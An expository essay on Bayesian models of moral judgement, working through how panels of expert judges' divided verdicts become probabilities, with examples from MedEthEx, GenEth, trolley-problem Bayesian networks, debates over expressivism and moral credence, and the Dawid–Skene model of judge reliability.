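# Bayesian models of moral judgement and how they represent disagreement among expert judges

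## Bayesian inference and panels of judges

A Bayesian model of moral judgement turns people's verdicts on moral cases into probabilities. These people are the judges, and a verdict is one judge's answer on one case, usually "permissible" or "impermissible". Some models use the general public as judges, and others use experts chosen for their training or professional experience, such as ethicists, clinicians and trained annotators. Expert judges often disagree, and a hospital ethics committee, or a program meant to help one, still has to deal with a case that six ethicists call permissible and four call impermissible. If the experts always agreed, there would be little to model, because a system that advised on moral cases could store their answers and generalise from them.

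Most of these models use the same arithmetic, which starts from Bayes' theorem, but they differ in what the resulting probability refers to.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the change in a degree of belief that new data call for. Write H for a hypothesis and D for the data. The prior, P(H), is the probability of the hypothesis before the data arrive. The likelihood, P(D | H), is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true; the vertical bar reads "given". The posterior, P(H | D), is the probability of the hypothesis once the data are in:

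P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

The denominator is the overall probability of the data, found by multiplying each hypothesis's prior by its likelihood and adding the products. Dividing by it makes the posteriors sum to one. A hypothesis's probability rises to the extent that the data are more probable under it than under its rivals.

Suppose an investigator wants to know the agreement share for an act, the proportion of a population of judges who would call it permissible. She considers only two values, 80% and 40%, and gives each a prior of 0.5. She picks one judge at random, who calls the act permissible. The posterior for the 80% hypothesis is (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 0.67. The next judge calls it impermissible. That answer had a probability of 0.2 under the 80% hypothesis and 0.6 under the 40% hypothesis, so the posterior for the 80% hypothesis falls to 0.40. It would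 be the same if the two judges had answered in the opposite order.

If the true share in the example is 60%, no amount of data will lead the investigator to it, because she never included it among her hypotheses. Bayes' rule only redistributes belief among the hypotheses the modeller wrote down, so a model of moral disagreement can detect only the kinds of disagreement it has a hypothesis for.

### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about verdicts

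Judges may disagree about a case only because they hold different beliefs about the facts. Schuster and Kilov point out in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) that two dermatologists who disagree about whether a mole is cancerous can order a biopsy. If they disagree about treatment, their profession's standards of care may settle the matter. But two ethicists can know everything relevant about a patient and still disagree about whether her doctor should press her to reconsider, and they have no equivalent test to settle the question.

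A case is ambiguous when competent judges who know the same facts give different verdicts. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, Alejandro Rosas makes a similar distinction for machines. If a machine acts badly because it reasoned badly about the facts, he holds its designer responsible. In a dilemma where moral views conflict, someone is likely to call the decision unethical whatever the machine decides, however well it has established the facts.

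The annotations in *Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) separate the two kinds of disagreement in the same people on the same cases. The paper uses 100 everyday dilemmas to test whether language models treat demographic groups fairly, and three annotators labelled each dilemma independently. In one dilemma, a teacher sees a colleague, who is also a close friend, bullying students and must either keep silent or report it. The annotators marked which option was better for the person described (here, the friend), regardless of its overall morality. They also chose what the teacher should do, once from the dilemma alone and once after reading each option's consequences.

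Any two annotators agreed on who benefits in 94 to 98% of the dilemmas. They agreed on what to do in 65 to 68% of them before reading the consequences and in 66 to 69% afterwards.

Raw percentages flatter people who have only two options, since two annotators who tossed coins would match half the time. Fleiss's kappa, a standard measure of agreement among several raters, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

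Observed agreement is the proportion of pairs of raters who match, averaged over the cases. Chance agreement is what that proportion would be if every rater answered at random, choosing each option as often as the whole group did. Kappa is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. For the first decision, the average pair matched 66% of the time. If the two options were about equally popular, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.66 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.32, the value Shafiei and colleagues report. Kappa rises to 0.36 after the consequences, and it is 0.92 for the question of who benefits.

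Shafiei and colleagues describe 0.32 to 0.36 as moderate agreement and attribute it to the moral ambiguity of many of the dilemmas. A widely used verbal scale would call it only "fair", though that scale is based on little more than its makers' opinion. The gap between 0.92 and 0.36 is solid evidence, but the rise from 0.32 to 0.36 is much weaker. The consequences were in the same spreadsheet row as the dilemma, and annotators were only told not to read them before the first decision. With three people and 100 dilemmas, a difference of 0.04 could also easily be noise. "Better for this person" is not a purely factual matter either, since it depends on a view of what is good for people. The description of the annotation does not give the three annotators' training or profession, so the result applies to ethicists only by analogy. Still, most of the disagreement about verdicts seems to have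 remained when the annotators shared the same facts. Shafiei and colleagues then took a majority vote on every item, which gave them the single label they needed but removed the record of disagreement.

### Ethics advisers that depended on agreement

Early programs that learned from ethicists made no allowance for ambiguous cases. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers on one type of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option receives a score on each of three duties (avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy), from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction.

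One training case concerns a patient who refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. Trying again scores (+2, +2, −1) and accepting the refusal scores (−2, −2, +2). According to the project's ethicist and the bioethics literature she drew on, accepting is correct. Subtracting the worse option's scores from the better one's gives (−4, −4, +3), which the program uses as a positive example. Reversing the signs gives a negative example, (+4, +4, −3). MedEthEx then uses inductive logic programming to search for a rule that covers every positive example and no negative example. Four of the 18 possible cases were enough to produce a readable principle that the health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good.

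If a second ethicist looks at the same patient and concludes that the health worker should try again, her verdict makes (+4, +4, −3) a positive example and (−4, −4, +3) a negative one. Each point is then both positive and negative, and no rule can both cover a point and leave it out. Schuster and Kilov point out that MedEthEx needs a definitive response for each training case and cannot learn from two trainers who disagree, so its advice approximates what one particular ethicist would have said.

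Anderson and colleagues, who made the program, acknowledged that it could learn only to the extent that ethical experts agree. They chose biomedical ethics partly because they thought experts agreed more there than elsewhere in applied ethics, and they proposed that an advisory program should leave difficult decisions to its user.

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, extended the method to any domain where a consensus of ethicists could supply the answers, including assisted driving and search and rescue. GenEth could detect contradictions, where two cases had identical scores but opposite verdicts. The ethicist then had to find what distinguished the cases, either a relevant feature missing from the scores or a finer difference of degree in an existing feature. This repair is sensible when one person, or a group that agrees, has judged both cases, but it does not help when two people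 see the same features to the same degree in a single case and weigh them differently. Anderson and Anderson thought GenEth could at least expose such a disagreement for discussion, but they held that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. Five years later, in their contribution to the collection by Poulsen and colleagues, they still recommended keeping humans in the loop where "the ethics is not agreed upon".

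That selection matters when interpreting their test of GenEth. Five ethicists answered 28 questions across four domains, and 123 of the 140 answers, or 88%, matched the program's. But 60% of the questions came from the training cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who matched on all 28. The other four matched on 95 of 112 answers, about 85%. No question had a majority of answers against the program. Most of the disagreement was in one domain, refusal of treatment, which MedEthEx had covered eight years before. Some of the cases were ambiguous even in a field that the program's makers had chosen for its consensus.

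Both programs are now of historical interest, and later programs that give advice on medical ethics cover more kinds of case. *METHAD*, by Meier, Hein and colleagues, presents an algorithm for a range of dilemmas that arise in medical institutions. Anderson and Anderson move towards the Bayesian approach near the end of the 2014 paper, where they suggest that each clause of a learned rule might have a probability, which one could perhaps estimate from the size of the majority behind its training cases. A split vote would then be data, whereas in GenEth it was a reason to leave the decision to people.

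In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) set out to find dilemmas on which moral theories conflict. They prompted a language model to answer as five personas: a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist. Each dilemma had two wordings that swapped the outcomes of "yes" and "no", so a persona that consistently preferred one outcome had to change its answer between them. Of 657 usable scenarios, from a set already labelled highly ambiguous, the researchers kept the 218 in which at least one persona consistently favoured one outcome and at least one other consistently favoured the opposite. They used the personas' answers to find candidates for ambiguous cases, not to establish the moral truth. Because the judges are AI personas rather than experts, the results do not show how real ethicists would divide on these cases.

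### The example panel

The example uses an invented panel of ten expert judges and five cases, small enough to calculate by hand. All ten judges have the same facts about each case, so they can disagree only about the verdict. P stands for "permissible" and I for "impermissible".

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Tally (P–I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | 10–0 |
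| B | I | I | I | I | I | I | I | I | I | I | 0–10 |
| C | P | P | P | P | P | P | I | I | I | I | 6–4 |
| D | P | P | P | P | P | P | I | I | I | I | 6–4 |
| E | P | P | P | I | I | I | P | P | P | I | 6–4 |

Cases C, D and E are ambiguous, and six judges permit each while four forbid it. The same six judges permit C and D, but only three of them permit E, along with three of the four who forbid C and D.

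In cases A and B every pair of judges agrees, and in each of the other three cases 21 of the 45 pairs agree, so the average agreement over the five cases is 0.68. The judges answered "permissible" 28 times out of 50, so chance agreement is 0.56² + 0.44², or 0.51, and kappa for the whole panel is 0.35. That happens to lie between the two values for the annotators' decisions in 2026. But kappa depends only on how many judges gave each answer in each case, so it would still be 0.35 if the votes on case D were reshuffled among the ten judges.

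### From a tally to a probability

The simplest Bayesian model of a divided panel estimates the agreement share, which takes the symbol θ. It replaces the investigator's two hypotheses with every value of θ between 0 and 1. The model assumes that the ten judges are a random sample from some larger population of judges, and that each answers independently once θ is fixed. The probability of six permissive verdicts out of ten is then

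P(6 of 10 | θ) = 210 × θ⁶ × (1 − θ)⁴

where 210 is the number of ways to choose six judges out of ten. A uniform prior treats all values of θ as equally probable at the start. Multiplying it by the likelihood leaves a posterior proportional to θ⁶(1 − θ)⁴. Statisticians call this curve a beta distribution, Beta(7, 5). In general a uniform prior with k permissive verdicts and m impermissible ones gives Beta(k + 1, m + 1), so the prior has the same effect as one extra vote on each side.

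The mean of Beta(7, 5) is 7/12, or about 0.58, which is also the probability that an eleventh judge from the same population would permit the act. The area under the curve above θ = 0.5 is about 0.73, which is the probability that most judges in the population would permit it. Neither number is the probability that the act *is* permissible. Calculating that probability requires a further assumption about what the verdicts are evidence of, for example about how reliable the judges are.

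With only ten votes, the prior still affects the result. A modeller who expected opinion to be fairly evenly divided might begin with Beta(5, 5), which is equivalent to adding four votes on each side to the uniform prior. The posterior mean would then be 0.55 and the probability of a permissive majority 0.68. Random sampling is probably the more fragile assumption in practice, since somebody usually picks an expert panel, and ten ethicists from one department may tell us little about ethicists elsewhere.

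The calculation is the same for C, D and E because it uses only the tally. It does not take into account that the same six people permitted both C and D. If the panel is ten times as large and splits in the same proportion, the posterior becomes Beta(61, 41). The table compares this posterior with those for the 6–4 split and the unanimous case A.

| Tally (P–I) | Posterior | Mean of θ | 95% interval for θ | Probability that most judges permit | Probability that two further judges disagree with each other |
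|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–0 | Beta(11, 1) | 0.92 | 0.72 to 1.00 | over 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 6–4 | Beta(7, 5) | 0.58 | 0.31 to 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| 60–40 | Beta(61, 41) | 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

With a hundred judges, the interval for θ shrinks to about a third of its width, and the probability that a majority would permit the act rises to 0.98. About four judges in ten still forbid it, so an adviser who reported only the 0.98 would make the case seem more settled than it is. The probability that two further judges contradict each other rises slightly, from 0.45 to 0.48, because the larger sample makes values of θ far from 0.5, which were still plausible after ten votes, very improbable. Further votes in the same proportion would leave it at 0.48.

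## What the probabilities in an ethical model refer to

If an advisory program prints "permissible: 0.6" for case C, the number can refer to at least five things. Some concern the judges, others the facts of the case, and others morality itself, and new evidence affects each differently.

### Five meanings of "0.6 permissible"

The probability may be an estimate of the share of expert judges who agree with a given moral judgement, which is a fact about people, like the proportion of voters who favour a tax.

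A probability in the model may also be the chance that the next judge will permit the act. A modeller who has only the tally uses the posterior mean both for this chance and for the estimate of the agreement share, so the two are easy to confuse. They differ once the modeller knows something about the next judge. In the example panel, the same six of the ten judges permitted cases C and D. With a uniform prior, their six verdicts on D give a chance of 7/8, or 0.88, that an eleventh judge who permitted C will also permit D. For an eleventh judge who forbade C, the chance is 1/6, or 0.17. The estimate of the agreement share for D, based on all ten votes, is 0.58 regardless of who the next judge is.

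Other models assume that the case has a correct answer, called the latent verdict, which nobody observes. In these models, a probability of 0.6 is a degree of belief that the correct answer is "permissible".

A probability in an ethical model can also be a credence in a moral theory. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who has £20 and could buy either a restaurant meal or bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do but not whether she is obliged to give it away. If she has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that permits the meal and 0.4 in one that forbids it, she might report a probability of 0.6 that the meal is permissible.

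Finally, the doubt may be entirely about a fact. Suppose every judge accepts that a doctor may press a patient to reconsider if and only if the patient has misunderstood her prognosis. If the probability that she has misunderstood is 0.6, the probability that pressing her is permissible is also 0.6.

| What 0.6 refers to | Effect of more judges | Effect of more facts about the case |
|---|---|---|
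| Agreement share | The estimate settles on the true share, which may well be 0.6 | Judges may answer differently, which gives a new share to estimate |
| Chance that the next judge permits | It settles on the share among judges like the next one | It changes if the new facts would sway that judge |
| Probability that the latent verdict is "permissible" | It moves towards 0 or 1 if the judges are independent and right more often than wrong | The correct verdict may change |
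| Credence in a theory that permits the act | None, unless verdicts count as evidence about theories | The theory may stop permitting the act, while the credence in it stays the same |
| Probability of a fact on which the verdict depends | None, unless the judges know something about that fact | It moves towards 0 or 1 |

If 60 of 100 judges call an act permissible and 40 call it impermissible, the estimated agreement share is 0.60. But a modeller who assumes that the judges are independent, and that each is right 70% of the time, would be almost certain that the latent verdict is "permissible". One adviser could report the agreement share as 0.60 and another could report the probability of that verdict as over 0.99, using the same votes and without either making an arithmetic mistake.

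### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and can shrink as data accumulate, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the thing under study and does not. A prediction of the next verdict contains both. Score "permissible" as 1 and "impermissible" as 0, and measure the unpredictability of the next score by its variance:

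Variance of the next verdict = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

Here θ is the agreement share and E is an average over its posterior. The first term is variation among judges, which would remain even if the modeller knew θ exactly. The second is the modeller's ignorance of θ. For the 6–4 vote, the total is 0.243, of which 0.224 is variation and 0.019 is ignorance. Even with a panel of only ten, adding judges could remove only about 8% of the uncertainty about the next verdict. After a 60–40 vote, it could remove about 1%.

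How much uncertainty counts as irreducible depends on what the model includes. When the modeller learns that the next judge permitted case C, the variance of that judge's verdict on case D falls from 0.243 to 0.109, whereas any number of extra votes on D alone would have left it near 0.243. Some of the variance that seemed irreducible therefore came from not knowing who was answering.

Uncertainty about a latent verdict, a correct moral theory or a fact about a patient is epistemic, because each has a single right answer, if it has one at all. There may still be no known way to reduce that uncertainty. A modeller who mistakes a lasting difference in values for uncertainty about a latent verdict will expect adding more judges to settle the question, when the judges will continue to disagree.

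The formula alone does not show which kind of probability a program outputs. *On the Meaning of Uncertainty for Ethical AI* (Bird, Williamson and Leonelli, 2023) gives the example of a neural network that sorts individuals into classes. If the modeller fits the network to the data by maximum likelihood, its outputs are broadly estimates of how often each class occurs among individuals with the same features. If the modeller puts a prior on the network's parameters, the outputs express the modeller's own uncertainty. Bird and colleagues argue that people who act on such a number adopt the modeller's uncertainty as their own, so they need to know which kind it is. In ethics, a user could easily mistake a forecast of what ethicists would say for a degree of confidence about what is right.

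### A trolley problem with uncertain facts

In the standard trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Philosophers stipulate these outcomes so that only the moral question remains. A Bayesian network instead treats the outcomes as uncertain. It is a diagram with a node for each uncertain quantity, arrows from causes to effects, and a table for each node that gives its probabilities conditional on the nodes that point to it.

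Suppose a power failure can disable both the trolley's brakes and its horn. If the brakes fail and the horn is silent, the five will die. Otherwise, the trolley stops or they jump clear. The probabilities below are invented.

| | If the power has failed (probability 0.8) | If the power is on (probability 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| The horn is silent | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.12 |

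Given the state of the power supply, the brakes and the horn are independent, so each entry in the last row is the product of the two above it. The probability that the five will die if nobody pulls the lever is 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.60. A modeller who overlooked the shared cause would multiply the overall probabilities of failed brakes (0.78) and a silent horn (0.72) and get 0.56.

Evidence about one part of the network also changes the probabilities of other parts. If the bystander sees that the brakes have failed, the probability of a power failure rises to 0.92. That makes a silent horn more probable too, and the probability that the five will die rises to 0.77.

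For a judge who thinks pulling the lever is permissible exactly when the five would otherwise die, 0.60 is also the probability that the act is permissible. A second judge might compare expected deaths, which are three if the bystander does nothing and one if he pulls a lever that is sure to work, and so permit the act whenever the probability of the five dying is above 0.2. A third, who thinks it wrong to redirect a threat onto someone who was safe, forbids it at any probability. The second and third judges can be certain of their verdicts while unsure of the facts, and a better forecast would not settle their disagreement about what makes the act permissible.

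Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, propose a framework for a self-driving car that faces a similar choice, between a default route with three pedestrians and another with two. They suggest Bayesian networks for facts that depend on one another, such as bad weather and the risk to pedestrians. But they also assign a probability to each ethical priority given each fact, and multiply the two sorts of probability to find an act's expected utility. Weather records can show that a probability of rain was badly chosen, but no record can show this for a 0.6 probability of prioritising pedestrians. Upreti and colleagues describe that number as the degree to which the car should emphasise that goal, so it is a weight that somebody has to choose, and calling it a probability obscures this.

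Checking every combination becomes impractical in large networks. Three yes-or-no variables have eight combinations, but thirty have over a billion, and sixty have so many that a computer checking a billion a second would need about 37 years. Better methods use the missing arrows to deal with one variable at a time, as the calculation above did with the power supply. They are fast when the network resembles a chain or a tree. In a densely connected network, removing one variable forces the program to keep a table covering all of its neighbours, and the table doubles in size with each yes-or-no variable it includes.

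No known algorithm avoids this growth for every network. A programmer can turn any logical formula into a Bayesian network by giving each input the probabilities of a fair coin and making each "and", "or" and "not" a node whose value is fully determined by its parents. The output has a probability above zero exactly when some combination of inputs makes the formula true, so exact inference can determine whether such a combination exists. That problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so exact inference is NP-hard too. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution.

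Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, counts probabilistic causal inference among several sources of intractability in ethics and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. But these results concern the worst case. A clinical case with a dozen uncertain yes-or-no facts has only 4,096 combinations, which a computer can list instantly, and random sampling often approximates larger networks well enough. Intractability matters more for a machine that must predict the consequences of its acts in an open-ended world.

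### Expressivism and degrees of moral certainty

Assigning probabilities to the agreement share, the next verdict or the facts of a case is ordinary. Assigning them to a latent verdict or a moral theory is more controversial, because the probability then applies to a moral claim. Sepielli (2018) lists assigning intermediate probabilities to moral propositions as one of the three most serious worries about treating moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty.

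One such worry starts from expressivism, the view that a moral judgement expresses a desire-like attitude and not a belief about how things are. (Philosophers often call the underlying view of the mind non-cognitivism.) Michael Smith published the argument in 2002, and it reappeared as a book chapter, *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (2009). It runs as follows:

1. Moral judgements vary in certitude (how confident the person is), importance (how much the person thinks the matter counts) and robustness (how stable the confidence is when new information arrives).
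2. Certitude and importance vary independently. Someone may be sure that white lies are a minor wrong and only suspect that eating factory-farmed chicken is a major one.
3. If moral judgements are desires, features of desires must account for all this variation.
4. Desires vary only in their strength and in the stability of that strength over time.
5. Stability can account for robustness, but strength cannot account for both certitude and importance.
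6. So moral judgements are not desires.

Certitude and robustness are easy to tell apart in a Bayesian model. The 6–4 and 60–40 votes make the modeller about equally confident that the next judge will permit the act (0.58 and 0.60). If ten more judges then all permit it, the probability rises to 0.77 for the smaller panel but only to 0.63 for the larger one, so the belief based on the larger panel is more robust. Neither probability measures importance, which a model has to represent separately.

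Expressivists have mostly attacked the fourth premise by looking for more structure. In *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, Lenman (2003) suggests that a person who wonders whether an act is wrong is wondering what a better-informed and cleverer version of herself would want her to do. Certitude is then her confidence about what that improved self would want, and importance is how strongly it would want it. MacAskill and colleagues object that she can be sure what her improved self would want and still doubt that this makes the act right. Lenman allows that she may recognise several standards of improvement and be unsure whether they agree, but that is still doubt about what hypothetical people would want.

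Michael Ridge tried to fill the gap by adding a second factor, the strength of the person's desire to follow such an adviser relative to her other desires. MacAskill and colleagues object that falling in love would then make people less certain of their moral views, merely because it strengthens their other desires. If absolute strength mattered instead, depression would have the same effect.

Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, borrows an attitude called "being for", which Mark Schroeder introduced to explain how moral words keep their meaning inside negations and other complex sentences. On this account, to think murder wrong is to be for blaming people for murder. Certitude is how strongly someone is for blaming, and importance is how much blame she is for. The two can vary independently. For example, a person who suspects that eating factory-farmed chicken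 is a major wrong is weakly for strong blame.

In *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, Bykvist and Olson (2012) accept that the account separates certitude from importance, but deny that being for behaves like certitude. Being for is a motivating attitude, so listlessness can weaken it without making anyone less sure that charity work is right. A utilitarian may also be certain that murder is wrong but not be for blaming murderers, because he thinks blame does more harm than good.

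Probabilities also need a maximum, but desires have no obvious one. Sepielli supplies one by analogy with the certainty that some event or other will occur. On his account, everyone is fully for "blaming or not blaming". Bykvist and Olson point out that a person who is nearly certain that an act is wrong is then more strongly for "blaming or not blaming" than for blaming. They compare this with wanting to be happy but wanting even more to be happy or not happy. An expressivist could reply that "being for" differs from ordinary preference, but would then have to explain how it still motivates action.

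The objection about comparisons matters most to a modeller. People can be more certain that 2 + 2 = 4 than that utilitarianism is true, and it is unclear what this comparison means if one certainty is a belief and the other a kind of desire. A model of the misinformed patient may multiply the probability that she has misunderstood by the probability that pressing her is permissible if she has misunderstood. The product makes sense only if both probabilities are on the same scale.

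Julia Staffel treats finding an attitude that comes in degrees as easier for the expressivist than showing that those degrees ought to obey the laws of probability. To show this, she looks for expressivist versions of the arguments philosophers give for the same requirement on ordinary belief. In a Dutch book argument, for instance, someone with a credence of 0.6 that an act is permissible and 0.6 that it is impermissible would pay 60p for a £1 bet on each claim, spending £1.20 when she can win only £1. There is no agreed way to settle bets on moral claims, but the bettor would lose 20p whichever bet won, so the example still shows that her two credences are inconsistent.

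Ridge (2018) gives up the search for structure. He argues that expressivists can say exactly what their opponents say about certitude, because confidence in a moral judgement is the same thing as confidence in anything else. Makins (2022), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, looks instead to the conflicting attitudes that one person can have towards the same thing. The debate remains open. Björkholm, Bykvist and Olson (2020) say in *Quasi-realism and normative certitude* that all the replies up to 2016 have been found wanting, but every rebuttal they cite is by Bykvist and Olson.

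If the argument works, it counts against combining expressivism with credences in moral theories, or with a latent verdict that is more than a fact about people. It does not show that moral credences are impossible, because one can equally well reject expressivism. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects it because he thinks people can have genuine beliefs about moral questions. MacAskill and colleagues find it incredible to deny moral uncertainty, and they report that leading expressivists agree. An expressivist modeller can still use agreement shares, predictions of verdicts and probabilities of facts. She can also use a latent verdict if she defines it as what judges would say with full information, an idea close to Lenman's improved self.

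### Necessary moral truths

A second objection applies even if moral judgements are beliefs. Its premises are these:

1. Basic moral principles, if true, are necessarily true. Whether a particular lie is wrong may depend on its circumstances, but whether lying *in exactly those circumstances* is wrong could not have been otherwise.
2. A coherent agent spreads probability over the ways things could be, so she gives probability 1 to whatever holds in all of them and 0 to whatever holds in none.
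3. So a coherent agent gives every basic moral principle a probability of 1 or 0, and never 0.6.

The second premise is too strong if "could be" has the same sense as in the first. The usual axioms of probability require certainty about logical truths, but not about every necessary truth. "Water is H₂O" is, on a common view, necessarily true, but a chemist who gave it a probability of 0.6 before anyone had done the experiments did not contradict herself. Someone who is unsure whether pleasure is the only good does not contradict herself either. The relevant possibilities are the ones her evidence and reasoning leave open.

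The objection has more force if pure reasoning can establish moral truths, since a perfect reasoner would then have no doubts. But the same would hold for mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is necessarily true or necessarily false, yet mathematicians can reasonably be fairly confident of it without a proof or a counterexample. Björkholm and colleagues use it as a comparison for certainty about moral claims. Limited reasoners can spread probability over answers they have not ruled out, including some that are in fact impossible.

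A drawback of this reply is that the axioms no longer guarantee that a person's credences are consistent, since she may give positive probability to a theory that contains a contradiction nobody has noticed. The axioms can still apply where she sees the connections, so that her credences in "permissible" and "impermissible" must add up to 1. MacAskill and colleagues also do not require precise numbers for moral credences. An adviser's "0.6" is therefore a rough summary of the current state of someone's reasoning, and further argument can change it without any new fact or judge.

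The objection that moral truths are necessary applies to credences in moral theories, and to the probability of a latent verdict once all the facts of the case are fixed. It does not apply to the share of ethicists who agree, or to the probability of the next ethicist's verdict, because ethicists could have answered differently even if moral truths are necessary.

### When a verdict is evidence

Even someone who accepts moral probabilities needs a reason to let a judge's answer change them. Write M for the claim that an act is permissible and V for a judge's verdict of "permissible". Bayes' rule gives

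P(M | V) / P(not M | V) = [P(V | M) / P(V | not M)] × [P(M) / P(not M)]

The fraction in square brackets on the left measures how much more probable the verdict is if the act is permissible than if it is not. Suppose the probability of M starts at 0.5. If the judge answers correctly 70% of the time whichever answer is right, her verdict that the act is permissible raises the probability of M to 0.7. If she would call the act permissible with probability 0.7 whether or not it was, the fraction is 1 and the probability of M stays at 0.5. Her confidence and training matter only if they are connected to whether M is true.

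Ethicists have no equivalent of the dermatologist's biopsy to show how often they were right. A modeller can check ethicists' answers on unanimous cases such as A and B, but accuracy on those cases is weak evidence of accuracy where competent judges disagree. Upbringing, professional custom or shared teachers may also fully explain an ethicist's verdict. If she would have given the same answer whatever the moral truth was, her verdict is no evidence of what that truth is.

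If moral reflection tracks the truth, at least roughly, experts might be more reliable than other people because they know more of the arguments and notice more inconsistencies. That is plausible, but two ethicists can reason consistently from conflicting premises. MacAskill and colleagues explain how to act on credences but largely set aside how far disagreement should change moral beliefs, so they give no rule for deriving credences from a panel's votes.

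The alternative is to define the correct verdict through the judges, for example as the answer that competent people would converge on after full information and long discussion. A verdict given today is then evidence of that answer, as an early poll is evidence about an election. This definition answers both the expressivist and the sceptic, but it turns claims about the latent verdict into predictions about people. If the judges would still be split 60 to 40 after that discussion, the latent verdict does not exist.

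The probability of a latent verdict depends on an answer to this problem. So does a credence in a theory if it is derived from panel votes, but not if it rests on the arguments themselves. Agreement shares do not depend on an answer because, if the sample is fair, verdicts are clearly evidence of what judges think.

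## Models that treat disagreement as error

When two radiologists disagree about whether an X-ray shows disease, at least one of them is wrong. Some models treat moral disagreement the same way. They assume that each case has a latent correct verdict and that a judge who reports a different one has made a mistake.

The standard model of this kind comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Its data came from five anaesthetists who rated 45 patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale.

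### Judges of known reliability

The calculation is simplest when the modeller already knows how reliable the judges are. Suppose every judge reports the latent verdict with probability 0.8, whichever verdict it is, and the two verdicts are equally probable before the vote. A judge's "permissible" is then four times as probable if the act is permissible as if it is not (0.8 against 0.2), and her "impermissible" is four times as probable if it is not. If the judges err independently, these ratios multiply. For a 6–4 vote,

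odds that the act is permissible = 4⁶ / 4⁴ = 4² = 16

Odds of 16 to 1 correspond to a probability of 0.94. Only the size of the lead matters, so votes of 2–0 and 51–49 would also give 0.94. A 60–40 vote has a lead of 20, which gives odds of about a trillion to one.

The model's assumptions make the vote behind that near-certainty almost impossible. If a hundred independent judges were each right 80% of the time, about 80 of them would normally agree, and they would split as evenly as 60–40 in about four cases in a million. Because the calculation fixes reliability at 0.8, the close vote cannot lower that estimate. A reliability of 0.6 would make a 60–40 vote unsurprising, but the odds in favour of the majority's judgement would still be over 3,000 to 1.

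### Estimating reliability without an answer key

In practice, the modeller does not know the reliabilities. The Dawid–Skene model gives each judge a table of probabilities and estimates it from the verdicts. This is the table for an invented judge who is strict:

| | She answers "permissible" | She answers "impermissible" |
|---|---|---|
| Latent verdict is "permissible" | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Latent verdict is "impermissible" | 0.05 | 0.95 |

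Because she rarely permits anything, her permission is strong evidence. It multiplies the odds that the act is permissible by 12 (0.60/0.05), while her refusal divides them by only 2.4 (0.95/0.40). A single reliability figure would not show this difference.

If the modeller knew every judge's table, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each latent verdict:

P(latent verdict is v | all the answers) ∝ π(v) × the product, over the judges, of P(judge's answer | v)

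Here π(v) is the proportion of cases whose latent verdict is v, and ∝ means "proportional to". If the modeller instead knew the latent verdicts, she could fill in each table by counting. As she knows neither, she alternates between them:

1. Take each case's vote share as a first guess at the probability that its latent verdict is "permissible".
2. Estimate each judge's table from her answers, giving each possible latent verdict a weight equal to its current probability.
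3. Use the tables in Bayes' rule to calculate new probabilities for the latent verdicts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This is the expectation-maximisation, or EM, algorithm.

With only five cases in the example panel, it makes sense to estimate one reliability per judge instead of a table. The vote shares for "permissible" are 1 for case A, 0 for B and 0.6 for C, D and E. Judge 1 voted with the majority every time, so her expected proportion of correct answers is (1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6)/5, or 0.76. Judges 2 and 3 gave the same answers, so they also score 0.76. Judges 4 to 6 score 0.72, judges 7 to 9 score 0.68, and judge 10, who was in the minority on all three ambiguous cases, scores 0.64.

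A judge with a reliability of 0.76 changes the odds by a factor of 0.76/0.24, or 3.17. The factors for the other scores are 2.57, 2.13 and 1.78. With a uniform prior on the two verdicts, the odds for case C are

(3.17³ × 2.57³) / (2.13³ × 1.78) ≈ 32

so the probability that the act is permissible is about 0.97. In case E, judges 7 to 9 change sides with judges 4 to 6, and the probability is about 0.91.

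A second round widens the gaps between the judges' reliabilities, which become 0.97, 0.81, 0.59 and 0.43, and raises the probabilities for both cases above 0.99. Judge 10's reliability is now below 0.5, so the model treats her "impermissible" as evidence that the act is permissible. With further rounds, the reliabilities approach 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. In the limit, the model treats judges 1 to 3 as infallible and leaves no doubt about any case.

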